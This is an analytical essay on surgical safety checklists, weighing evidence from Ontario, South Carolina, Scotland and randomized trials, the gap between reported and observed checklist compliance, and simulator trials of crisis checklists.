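*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) had the large sample that the trial lacked, covering about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Nearly all of the province's hospitals adopted a surgical checklist between 2008 and 2010, and from July 2010 the health ministry required them to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues asked each hospital when it started using a checklist, then compared a three-month period ending three months before that date with one beginning three months after it.

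The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before hospitals adopted the checklist and 0.65% after. The complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

This result leaves open whether the checklist reduces deaths, though many people read it as proof that the checklist does nothing. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Because death was rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two death rates, so 1 means no change and 0.80 means about a fifth fewer deaths. About 71 of every 10,000 patients died before the checklist, so the interval is compatible with anything from 57 to 73 deaths per 10,000 afterward, with 65 as the best single estimate.

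Ontario's interval excludes an effect as large as the one in 2009. A fall in the same proportion would have left about 38 deaths per 10,000. Urbach and colleagues also quote an earlier pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies, in which the death rate with a checklist was 0.57 times the rate without one, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.76. Even the upper end of that interval is below the lower end of Ontario's. The Ontario data are still consistent with a reduction of 10% or even 20%, which would be well worth a two-minute exercise.

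Taylor, Leitch and colleagues objected strongly in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* (2014). They were interested parties, since two of them had led the Toronto part of the 2009 study and two worked for the Scottish government, which was promoting the checklist. They argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured too soon, because hospitals need time to learn to use a checklist. American veterans' hospitals prepared for about a year before training their teams, and then recorded 18% fewer deaths. But Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and reported that deaths nearly halved, which needs explaining if three months is too early. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

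Another objection was that the many low-risk operations in the Ontario study had hidden a larger benefit for riskier patients. Day surgery made up 61% of the operations, and few people die after it. But the death rate among patients who stayed in the hospital fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, or about 8%, much the same as for all patients. These inpatients also accounted for more than 90% of the deaths, so the day cases had little effect on the overall percentage change. The death rate after emergency operations, the riskiest group, fell from 4.51% to 4.12%.

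Taylor and colleagues wrongly took a P value of 0.07 from one of the analyses to mean a 93% certainty that some 70 people had died because the checklist was not used. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the checklist had no effect. It is not the probability that the checklist works, and it doesn't show whether the checklist or something else caused the difference.

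The critics' best objection was that hospitals might not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it almost every time, but nobody audited the reports, and the province did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use might explain their result. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or education when they introduced the checklist, so they did more than hand out a form. The study's complication figures also came from administrative records, which are a poor way to count complications and might have hidden a real change, though deaths are much harder to miscount.

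### Hospitals that volunteer

If training matters as much as supporters say, hospitals that receive a lot of it should do better than Ontario's. Starting in 2010, all South Carolina hospitals could join a twelve-step programme in which they adapted the checklist to local needs, tested it on a small scale, and had people observe and coach the teams. According to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the 14 hospitals that completed the programme performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery.

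*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a study that Haynes led, compares these 14 hospitals with 44 others in the state. Deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 in the 14 hospitals, and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. The researchers report a 22% difference between the groups, using a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts one group's change from the other's. The fall of 0.54 points and the rise of 0.21 points add up to a difference of 0.75 points, which is 22% of 3.38. The death rate in the hospitals that finished the programme fell by 16%.

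The calculation removes the effect of anything that changed every hospital in the state equally, such as better drugs, and the two groups had similar trends before the programme began. But each hospital's group depended on whether it chose to join and managed to finish. A hospital that completes twelve steps of a voluntary programme probably has stable management and cooperative surgeons, and it may well have been improving other things in the same three years. Hospitals that joined but failed to finish were counted with those that never joined. It would have been fairer to compare all the hospitals that signed up with those that did not, or to choose at random which hospitals got the coaching first.

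Scotland introduced the checklist across the whole country from 2008 as part of a national safety programme. The Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths* describes a study of 6.8 million operations between 2000 and 2014. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% after the checklist arrived, to 0.46 per 100 procedures, with no similar fall among patients who did not have surgery. Taylor and colleagues add that the rate had been flat for three years before then.

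The comparison with non-surgical patients rules out a general improvement in Scottish hospitals as the explanation, but not an improvement in surgery alone. Operative deaths have been falling in many places for other reasons, and the programme introduced other surgical safety measures at the same time. Scotland's national clinical director credited the checklist with a key role among several factors, which is fair, though nobody can say how large that role was. Gawande co-authored the study, and his research center advised on the rollout.

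### Patients who got the checklist and patients who did not

Other researchers look at which patients had a checklist. In one Dutch hospital that made the WHO checklist compulsory, teams completed it in full for 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that, compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 0.23 times as high for patients with a completed list, 1.16 times as high for those with a partly completed list, and 1.57 times as high for those with no list.

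Taken literally, this would mean that a full checklist prevents three in four deaths and that half a checklist does some harm. More likely, teams drop the checklist when they are rushing a very sick patient into surgery. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that a hospital does 9,000 planned operations, after which 0.5% of patients die, and 1,000 emergency operations, after which 5% die. The checklist has no effect on deaths, and teams complete it for 80% of the planned operations and 40% of the emergencies.

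| | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 7,600 | 56 | 0.74% |
| Checklist not completed | 2,400 | 39 | 1.63% |

A checklist that has no effect can appear to cut deaths by more than half if teams tend to skip it when they hurry and patients in hurried operations are more likely to die. Researchers can adjust for whether an operation was an emergency, but not for everything that makes a team hurry.

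Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. *Point prevalence of surgical checklist use in Europe* (Jammer, Ahmad and Aldecoa, 2015) covered 426 hospitals in 28 countries and found lower mortality among patients who had a checklist. Checklist use ranged from 0% to 99.6% of patients depending on the country, so the comparison is partly between health systems.

Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, analyzed the International Surgical Outcomes Study, which followed 44,814 patients having planned surgery at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. About 90% of the patients had a checklist. After adjustment, their odds of death were about half those of patients without one (odds ratio 0.49, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.77), but their odds of a complication were about the same (odds ratio 1.02).

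It is odd that deaths differed but complications did not, because a checklist that confirms antibiotics and blood supplies ought to save lives mainly by preventing complications. One possible explanation is that hospitals where everyone uses a checklist are also better at rescuing patients once something has gone wrong. Abbott and colleagues suggest that so few patients went without a checklist that a difference in complications was hard to detect. But deaths are much rarer than complications, so a difference in deaths should have been even harder to detect.

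They then pooled ISOS with ten earlier studies, including Ontario and the 2009 study. The odds of death were 0.75 times as high with a checklist (interval 0.62 to 0.92), and the odds of a complication were 0.73 times as high. Supporters often quote these figures, but the results vary between studies far more than chance would explain. The usual measure of this, I², was 87% for deaths, meaning that most of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. The pooled figure of 0.75 is therefore an average of quite different effects and does not show what effect to expect at any particular hospital. Nearly all the studies are also observational, so pooling them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Abbott and colleagues conclude that better results may simply reflect better care in hospitals where checklists are routine.

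Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only two of them randomized, and found that these events did not improve consistently. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a pooled analysis of seven studies with 37,339 patients, which found fewer complications and wound infections but no significant effect on deaths.

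### The BMJ debate

In August 2019 the medical journal BMJ published a debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, in which David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued yes and Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued no.

Urbach and Dimick find it surprising that a cheap sheet of reminders could prevent half of the deaths after surgery, since modern hospitals already required most of the steps and nobody has shown that any one of them lowers mortality. They think such a claim needs unusually good evidence, and that the evidence for it is weak. The main support comes from before-and-after studies done when surgical deaths were falling anyway. Neither the Norwegian trial nor the population-wide studies in Ontario and South Carolina found a significant reduction in deaths. Large effects appear only when researchers pick out the hospitals or patients that completed the checklist, which Urbach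 and Dimick call a "triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". They would still keep the checklist because it improves teamwork, involves nurses and raises staff satisfaction. But they worry that exaggerated claims will exhaust the patience of clinicians who have already had too many unproven safety measures imposed on them.

Haynes and Gawande answer that many studies in different settings and with different designs have found lower mortality, and that patients do better where teams use the checklist more fully. They see Ontario as an example of how not to introduce a checklist, and object that the study measured results three months after adoption and counted mostly outpatients. Scotland and South Carolina supported their hospitals properly and saw deaths fall. In South Carolina, the hospitals whose staff reported the greatest gains in teamwork also had the greatest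 falls in deaths, which fits the checklist's aim of getting teams to talk. They reply "We do not disagree" to the criticism that such studies only identify hospitals that were going to improve, but argue that even motivated teams need a tool and that the checklist is one of the best available.

Some of the figures in the exchange need correcting. Haynes and Gawande write that the South Carolina hospitals "saw a 22% reduction in mortality", but part of that 22% comes from a rise in deaths elsewhere in the state. Their figure for Scotland is 39%, while the government's is 36.6%. Urbach and Dimick call the Norwegian trial the only published randomized study, although de Jager and colleagues had counted two by 2016. Gawande declared royalties from writing about checklists.

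Haynes and Gawande concede that the checklist can't be separated from the programme around it, so the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what they are evaluating. Ontario is a direct test of the checklist as a sheet of paper that a government tells hospitals to use, and there it did not come close to halving deaths. South Carolina is the better guide to the sheet combined with a year or more of coaching, which Ontario did not test. It is reasonable to count the coaching as part of the checklist, but doing so makes it harder to test the claim that checklists reduce deaths. Urbach and colleagues complained in 2014 that their critics treated the lack of an effect as proof of poor implementation, and that hardly anyone considered that the checklist might not work. Supporters can avoid this only by defining good implementation beforehand and measuring it, which seldom happens.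 *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described how teams had completed the checklist. Those studies showed a clearer benefit for staff than for patients' complications and deaths.

### The estimate in 2026

Work from 2026 has done little to narrow the range. Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026), in *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed 18 randomized trials with 95,521 patients, covering research up to February 2025. The intervention significantly reduced deaths in four trials, but none of the four tested a surgical checklist. They concerned surgical technique in China, blood management in Brazil, and reviews of maternal deaths combined with best practice after caesareans in Senegal and Mali. The 2009 study found its clearest fall in deaths in poorer countries,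 where the case for a large effect is strongest. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026), a review of heart surgery, still describes the link between checklists and lower mortality as an association. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* reports on a newer stepped-wedge trial of a different list, which patients fill in themselves before and after surgery. It gives results for patients' understanding of health information, not for deaths.

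Ontario remains the best guide for a hospital in a rich country that adopts the checklist because of a rule. The best guess there is about 9% fewer deaths, but the plausible range runs from a fifth fewer to slightly more. Part of that 9% may be the general improvement in surgery. Hospitals that add serious training and coaching may see a larger reduction, though South Carolina's 16% to 22% is probably an upper estimate, given which hospitals finished the programme. Deaths could plausibly halve only where teams had been missing basic precautions, and the evidence for that is one uncontrolled study. The evidence on complications is better, especially for wound infections, because a missed antibiotic is a known cause and the checklist has an item for it.

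A trial would need about 86,000 patients in each group to detect a 10% fall from Ontario's inpatient death rate of 1.7%. Each group would be nearly as large as the total enrollment of all 18 of Phelan's trials. Researchers would also struggle to find hospitals that don't already use a checklist. They could still randomly assign some hospitals to receive the coaching a year or two before others, which would test the part of the argument that Haynes and Gawande now mainly rely on.

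## Checklists ticked and checklists carried out

Supporters of the surgical checklist blame Ontario's weak results on teams that only ticked the boxes. Researchers can test this kind of claim by comparing video of operations with the teams' own records. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 212 operations on blood vessels at one Belgian hospital. The teams recorded completing 95.5% of the items in the time-out before the first incision, but the videos showed that they completed 46.8%.

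Reported completion is the share of checklist items that a team records as done. Observed completion is the share that an independent observer or a recording shows the team doing. Fidelity is a broader measure of how far the team uses the checklist as intended, including whether people stop what they are doing, listen and raise concerns. A nurse can tick every box for a time-out that never took place, and a team can recite every item while some members are unpacking instruments.

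### Records against recordings

The Belgian hospital used a system called the OR Black Box, which records video and sound in the operating room, so no observer had to be there. Teams typically recorded 15 items as complete and carried out seven. The patient's name was the one item on which the records and the video largely agreed. In about 12% of operations, the team did not start a time-out. If the 46.8% average counts those operations as zero, the teams that started a time-out covered only about 53% of the items.

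Surgeons with more experience were less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it thoroughly. *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study (Turley and Brindle, 2026), treats this as a leadership problem, because the surgeon influences how seriously everyone else takes the checklist. But experienced surgeons may also have worked with the same colleagues for years and see less need to ask them questions. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers planned operations in one department.

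A gap between the checks recorded and the checks carried out had been found before. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that teams at a children's hospital carried out individual items poorly, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, report that that hospital's records showed the pre-incision checks as complete in every operation. They also describe a British project in which observers watched 294 operations at five hospitals. Later researchers compared records with practice using sound recordings (Salgado, Barber and Danic, 2019, *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*), observers in the room (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021, *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*)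 and video (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*).

| Setting | On the record | Observed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 212 vascular operations (Rennie and colleagues) | 95.5% of time-out items | 46.8% | Video |
| Denmark, 45 gynecological operations (Møller and colleagues) | 89% of items at all three pauses | 47% | Video |
| Australia, one hospital (Brown and colleagues) | 100% compliance | 3.5% | Observers |
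| United States, one hospital (Salgado and colleagues) | 97.6% compliance | 73.6% | Sound |
| Britain, 294 operations (Biffl and colleagues) | Checklist used in 95% | All information shared in 55% | Observers |

The rows are hard to compare because "compliance" can mean the share of items completed or the share of operations in which the team completed every item. If a team covers each of 15 items 90% of the time, and the omissions are independent, it completes the whole list in only about one operation in five. A very low figure like Brown's may therefore come from a strict definition rather than from teams ignoring the checklist. Salgado's 73.6% is probably some kind of average. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017) gives the results for single items, and teams asked whether the needle and sponge counts were complete in only 43% of operations, so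 they can't have carried out every item in 73.6%.

### Other explanations for the gap

Perhaps teams do the checks without announcing them. Møller and colleagues give the best evidence on this because they published results for all 28 items on their hospital's list. They counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right pause. By that standard, teams checked the pulse oximeter and the anesthesia machine in one operation each out of 45, though the video showed that they had done these checks silently. Teams counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually more than ten minutes before they closed the wound, so the count appeared in only 15 of the 36 sign-outs. When they discussed the patient's position, they did so before the anesthetic instead of at the time-out.

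The observed figure therefore understates the care that patients received. But those four items make up only 14% of the list, so counting them as done in every operation would close about a third of the 42-point gap between the records and the video. Team introductions cannot be done silently, yet the records showed them in 43 operations and the video showed them in three. The records also showed a sign-out in 42 operations, while the video showed one in 36.

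Whether a silent check is good enough depends on the item's purpose. A pulse oximeter works just as well if nobody mentions it, but an anesthesiologist who expects heavy bleeding has to say so to warn the nurse who would fetch the blood. The early sponge count falls between the two, since a sponge can still go missing in the last ten minutes.

Teams may also skip items that don't matter for the patient in front of them. Biffl and colleagues had operating room staff discreetly watch 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals. Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of cases, but discussed the likely blood loss in 19% and the length of the operation in 16%, and introduced themselves in 30%. These figures exclude items that observers marked as not applicable, but the researchers point out that introductions add little in a team that works together all the time, and that blood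 loss may seem irrelevant in a routine hernia repair.

A team may skip an item because it is irrelevant, but that doesn't explain why the team then records it as done. On a generous reading, a tick sometimes means "we considered this and it did not apply", especially if the form offers no other way to say so. The record is then ambiguous rather than false, but a hospital still can't use it to learn how often its teams discuss blood loss.

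The observers could also have made mistakes. In the Belgian study, two people rated each time-out separately and agreed well with each other, but less well with their own earlier ratings when they rescored the same recording. In Copenhagen, the researchers rated most operations together, and one of them rated the last ten alone. They might have missed a few mumbled items, but to explain the gap they would have had to miss about half of everything the teams said. If staff behave better when they know someone is recording them, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The Copenhagen recorder had been running for nearly a year by then, so this effect had probably worn off somewhat.

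The maker of the recording system has a commercial interest in finding a large gap between the checks ticked and the checks carried out, and the Copenhagen researchers watched their videos at its premises in Toronto. But Brown and Salgado found gaps with other methods. The records also missed some checks that were done. Teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud at sign-in in all 45 Copenhagen operations, but the nurse ticked it in only 39. This suggests careless recording as well as a tendency to make the team look good.

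In Copenhagen, the records correctly showed that every operation had a sign-in and a time-out, but they were unreliable about what people said during them. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't* therefore goes too far when it argues that self-reported compliance doesn't remotely correlate with reality.

### Compliance under a mandate

Health Quality Ontario's *Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance* defines the measure that Ontario's hospitals report publicly. A checklist is complete when a designated coordinator confirms that the team has dealt with all the necessary items at all three pauses, and each hospital reports the percentage of its operations with a complete checklist. Sault Area Hospital reported 97.79% for the third quarter of 2025/2026.

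The provincial figure stayed between 98.4% and 99.3% in every half-year from late 2018 to early 2023, according to Health Quality Ontario's *Surgical Safety Checklist*, and Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist* puts it at 99.5% for the first half of 2025. Reports from the early years ranged from 92% to 100%, according to Healthy Debate (2015). Hospitals can't use a figure this close to 100% to tell whether they are improving, and patients can't use it to tell which hospital is better.

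If the Copenhagen hospital had published the share of operations with all three pauses, the figure would have been 93% based on its records or 80% based on video. Teams covered only 47% of the checklist items, so even an accurate count of pauses would have made the hospital appear to do much better than it did.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anesthesiologists, 17 of them in Ontario, from January to August 2011, soon after Ontario's rule took effect. Most interviewees said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it as complete when it was not.

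An Ontario surgeon said nurses lean towards marking the list complete because otherwise "the manager will say how come this case went ahead". A nurse who ticks a box falsely avoids having to explain a blank one. A surgeon in British Columbia said a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. An Ontario anesthesiologist said the nurses had three boxes to tick on the electronic record, which leaves no way to show that a team did only half of the time-out.

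The incentives all favor ticking the checklist over carrying it out. Carrying it out takes the surgeon, the anesthesiologist and the nurses a minute or two together, and some of them may not want to stop, whereas one nurse can tick the box in a second. Turley and Brindle add that the person who reports compliance is often a member of the team and may be under pressure to report a good result. A mandate that makes the record public but provides nobody to check it adds pressure to complete the record, but not to carry out the checklist. Many of the staff Gagliardi interviewed had learned of the checklist from a letter or memo and had little or no training in it.

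These interviews can't show how common false ticks were. Only 51 of the 913 people who received an invitation took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. David Urbach, who led the Ontario study of deaths, was also a co-author of the interview study.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher at Harvard, drew a stronger conclusion in an editorial on that study. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape thought that gaming is universal and that the checklist likely failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used". What happened elsewhere makes this plausible, but it is an inference, because the province did not audit its hospitals' reports. Even if Leape was right, that doesn't show that the checklist would have saved lives if teams had used it. He also opposed the mandate, because he thought regulation works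 best once a practice of unquestioned value is already normal.

### When every item is done

Completing every item under observation is not enough either. Two surgeons at a German children's surgery department tested their colleagues by planting errors in the time-out. They randomly chose 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months and misstated one fact in each, such as the patient's name, age, sex, allergy, procedure or side. Almost nobody else in the room knew about the experiment, and a medical student or another helper noted whether anyone objected. The surgeons covered every item on the list in all 120 operations.

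Somebody spoke up about the error in 65 of these time-outs (54%), although the surgeons had expected more than 90%. Teams caught the wrong sex 77% of the time and the wrong age 30% of the time. Anesthesiologists raised 64% of the objections, nurses 28%, surgical trainees 6% and students 1%. By the standard of the Belgian and Danish studies, these time-outs were perfect, even though nearly half of the errors went unchallenged.

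The experiment probably makes teams look somewhat worse than they are. The ethics committee required the surgeon to correct any unnoticed error before the nurses' part of the time-out, so nurses had less chance to object. Nobody asked the people who stayed silent whether they had noticed, and some may have heard the wrong age and taken it for a slip of the tongue. But a junior doctor who notices the wrong side and says nothing is as dangerous as one who doesn't notice. Pilots fail in a similar way when they answer "flaps" without looking at them.

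Researchers have therefore tried to measure attention as well as whether items were completed. Møller and colleagues counted how many people in the room had stopped other tasks, such as opening instruments, putting on gloves or using a phone. On average, 86% were paying attention at the start of the sign-in, 77% during the time-out and 66% during the sign-out. In Colorado, 9% of Biffl's observers thought that most people on the team were inattentive, and 4% thought that the team treated the checklist as an empty routine.

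CheckPOINT, a newer rating tool, has an observer score a team from one to seven on how well it covered the items, how well people communicated, their attitude to the checklist, and how engaged they were. In the Belgian study, engagement scored lowest. Separate scores are useful because they distinguish a team that forgets items from one that recites them while people aren't paying attention, and these problems need different remedies. But the ratings are observers' judgments, and nobody has yet shown that raising a CheckPOINT score makes patients safer.

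*Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* reports that most time-outs at one hospital took less than a minute and that at least one person was actively distracted in 10.2% of them. Even so, ten time-outs stopped because someone raised a safety concern.

### Items or conversation

If so much depends on attention and speaking up, the benefit of a checklist might come mainly from getting people to talk, and the items themselves might matter little. *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2017) gives a rough comparison from one American project. Within 30 days of surgery, 23.6% of earlier patients had an adverse event, compared with 15.9% of patients whose teams had received only teamwork training and 8.2% of patients whose teams also used a checklist. At face value, the talking and the items contributed about equally. But the checklist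 group had only 73 patients, six of whom had an adverse event, so the second drop could be due to chance. The first drop comes from comparing patients treated in different periods.

Surveys in South Carolina suggest that how operating room staff talk to each other matters. Researchers asked staff to rate their teams before and after the state's voluntary checklist programme. Most reported a good safety culture overall, but many were neutral or negative about teamwork and readiness, and these ratings improved in the hospitals that took part. Molina and colleagues (2017) compared staff ratings with deaths at 31 of the state's hospitals. Hospitals that scored one point higher on a seven-point scale for respect, clinical leadership or assertiveness had death rates 20% to 30% lower. It is unclear whether better teamwork caused the lower death rates, because staff may also rate their teams more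 highly when patients do well.

The best-known success of a medical checklist came from intensive care. Peter Pronovost, a critical care doctor at Johns Hopkins, led a programme in Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors place in large veins. Its checklist covered five steps, which were washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes and clothing, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines that the patient no longer needed. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* gives the results for 108 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.)

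The checklist was only one part of the programme. Units also put all the supplies on one cart, let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, discussed every day whether each patient still needed the line, and received regular reports of their own infection rates. In a 2009 article in *The Lancet*, Charles Bosk, Mary Dixon-Woods, Christine Goeschel and Pronovost himself objected to the popular story that a simple checklist had produced the results. They argued that a technical fix can't by itself solve a social problem, such as a nurse's fear of correcting a doctor.

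Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues developed the explanation in *Explaining Michigan* (2011). Hospitals joined partly because others were joining, and regular contact turned the units into a community whose members did not want to let each other down. Staff came to see infections as preventable instead of as an unavoidable consequence of intensive care. Data on infection rates also kept the units under pressure. This account is convincing, but the researchers developed it after the programme had succeeded, and no group of units had received only the checklist.

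Michigan's programme also differed from Ontario's in what it measured. It held units accountable for infections, so a false tick on the checklist gained them nothing. Infection counts can be distorted too, since a unit that takes fewer blood samples finds fewer infections, but they are harder to falsify than a checklist. The approach didn't carry over easily to surgery. Roybal, Tsao and colleagues report in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children’s Surgery* that Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based programme for Michigan's operating rooms, did not reduce complications or deaths.

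Two large randomized trials then tested checklists that came with plenty of support. CHECKLIST-ICU (2016) randomly assigned 118 Brazilian intensive care units either to continue as usual or to use a checklist on daily rounds, set goals for each patient and have someone remind the doctors about them. Among the 6,761 patients in the randomized phase, 32.9% in the checklist units died in the hospital within 60 days, compared with 34.8% in the others, and after adjustment there was no significant difference (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.82 to 1.26). Staff in the checklist units rated their teamwork and safety climate higher, used gentler ventilator settings and heavily sedated fewer patients. Infections from central lines did not fall significantly.

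BetterBirth, published in 2017, tested the WHO's childbirth checklist in 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. The researchers matched the facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. Independent observers watched some of the births, so the figures for practices carried out don't depend on what staff ticked. Two months into the programme, birth attendants carried out 73% of essential practices in the coached facilities and 42% in the others. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. Yet among about 157,000 births, 15.1% in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others ended in the death of the baby or mother or in a serious complication for the mother (relative risk 0.99, interval 0.83 to 1.18).

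BetterBirth is the strongest evidence that disappointing results aren't always due to staff ticking boxes without doing the steps. Birth attendants carried out a much larger share of the practices on the checklist, but patients were no better off. Even at their best, attendants still skipped more than a quarter of the practices, but those would have to matter a great deal to explain why doing so many of the others made no visible difference. It is more likely that many of the deaths depended on things the checklist couldn't provide, such as the skill to resuscitate a newborn, a supply of blood or a nearby hospital able to operate.

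Every successful programme included both checklist items and conversation, so none of these studies cleanly separates their effects. Items seem to matter most where skipping a step directly causes harm, as with an unsterile catheter or a late antibiotic. In CHECKLIST-ICU, staff felt that they worked better together but the death rate did not change, which is a warning against relying on talk alone. The best trial would give every hospital the same checklist and training in its items, and randomly assign half the hospitals to coaching on how to speak up.

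### What raised fidelity

Hospitals can get their teams to use the checklist more fully. Brown and colleagues raised compliance from 3.5% to 63% over four rounds of changes, as measured by observers in five audits. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign for every profession involved, coached particular teams and adjusted the process when staff complained. A children's hospital raised compliance from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, according to ECRI (2014). One problem there was that everyone expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had defined the surgeon's role. The hospital had staff help adapt the list, clarified what each item meant and settled on a single way to run it.

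Other programmes have concentrated on feedback. In *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite*, Overdyk, Dowling and colleagues (2016) had auditors watch operating rooms by video and randomly chose which rooms received feedback during the work. Measures of safety and efficiency improved. Because the researchers randomized the rooms, this is better evidence than a before-and-after audit, though staff who move between rooms can carry new habits to the others. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) tried a cheaper method in Switzerland, in which colleagues watched each other's teams and commented immediately.

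In 2024 Etheridge and colleagues reported on reintroducing the checklist at two large hospitals in Singapore whose teams had already used it for years. They revised the list with staff, trained the teams and had observers rate operations before and after. Checklist use and teamwork both improved. There were no comparison hospitals, so the ratings may have risen partly because staff knew the checklist was under scrutiny again. *Adapting the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist to High-Income Settings*, by Turley, Kogut and colleagues, describes a plan for a similar study at three hospitals, which would also measure staff attitudes, patient safety and operating room efficiency.

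Most of these programmes let staff adapt the list, but a hospital can then raise its completion rate by removing the items that teams had been skipping. Lack of local ownership is a common explanation for the poor results in Ontario, where, according to MDedge, only nine of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had customized it. But many of the Canadian staff whom Gagliardi interviewed said their hospitals had changed the list a great deal, often to fit what people already did. Some small hospitals dropped the introductions, and others moved checks out of the operating room, so the team no longer discussed them together.

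Changing the format matters less than one might expect. Hospitals worry that with a checklist on a screen, the nurse will talk to the computer instead of the team. In the Belgian study, teams used a screen in 142 operations and paper in 70. They covered fewer items with the screen, but CheckPOINT ratings of communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly.

Recording operations makes it practical to check far more of them than observers in the room could. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues used OR Black Box recordings to assess checklists at seven North American academic hospitals. But a hospital that judges its teams by the number of items spoken aloud gives them a reason to say the items quickly, as Ontario's rule gave teams a reason to tick the boxes. The German surgeons' test with planted errors is harder to pass by reciting the list, because someone has to listen and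 object.

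## Emergency checklists and the time they take

Emergency checklists have been better tested in experiments than the lists crews run on every flight, because researchers can stage an emergency in a simulator as often as they like. In medicine, the results mostly favor the checklists. The best-known experiment is a randomized trial of checklists for operating-room crises, which Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013.

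### Crisis checklists in the simulator

In the trial, 17 teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area went through 106 staged emergencies, including cardiac arrest, heavy bleeding, a severe allergic reaction and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous overheating that some anesthetics trigger (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024, *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*). Each team handled half of its emergencies from memory and half with a set of crisis checklists, which lay by the anesthesia machine and at the nurse's work area. Most of the checklists were for a specific emergency, but two were for low blood pressure or low oxygen of unknown cause, so a team could start on them without a diagnosis.

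Three doctors watched the videos and marked each of 47 key steps as done or missed. Teams missed 23% of the steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the lists. After adjustment for the hospital, the scenario and practice during the day, they missed steps 0.28 times as often with the lists (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team worked both with and without the lists and did better with them, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

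The patient was a dummy, so the trial measured which steps teams carried out rather than survival. The 47 steps came from published treatment guidelines, and the lists presumably drew on the same guidelines, so teams with lists could read the steps they were scored on. Checklists are supposed to work this way, but they benefit patients only if the guidelines are right. The reviewers could probably see on the video whether a team was using a list, though an outside doctor who did not know the hypothesis rescored a random 15% of the data. Few real surgeons took part, and Gawande's group had developed the lists it tested.

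Some participants started using a checklist but put it down mid-crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. Gawande and colleagues concluded that putting the lists in operating rooms would not be enough.

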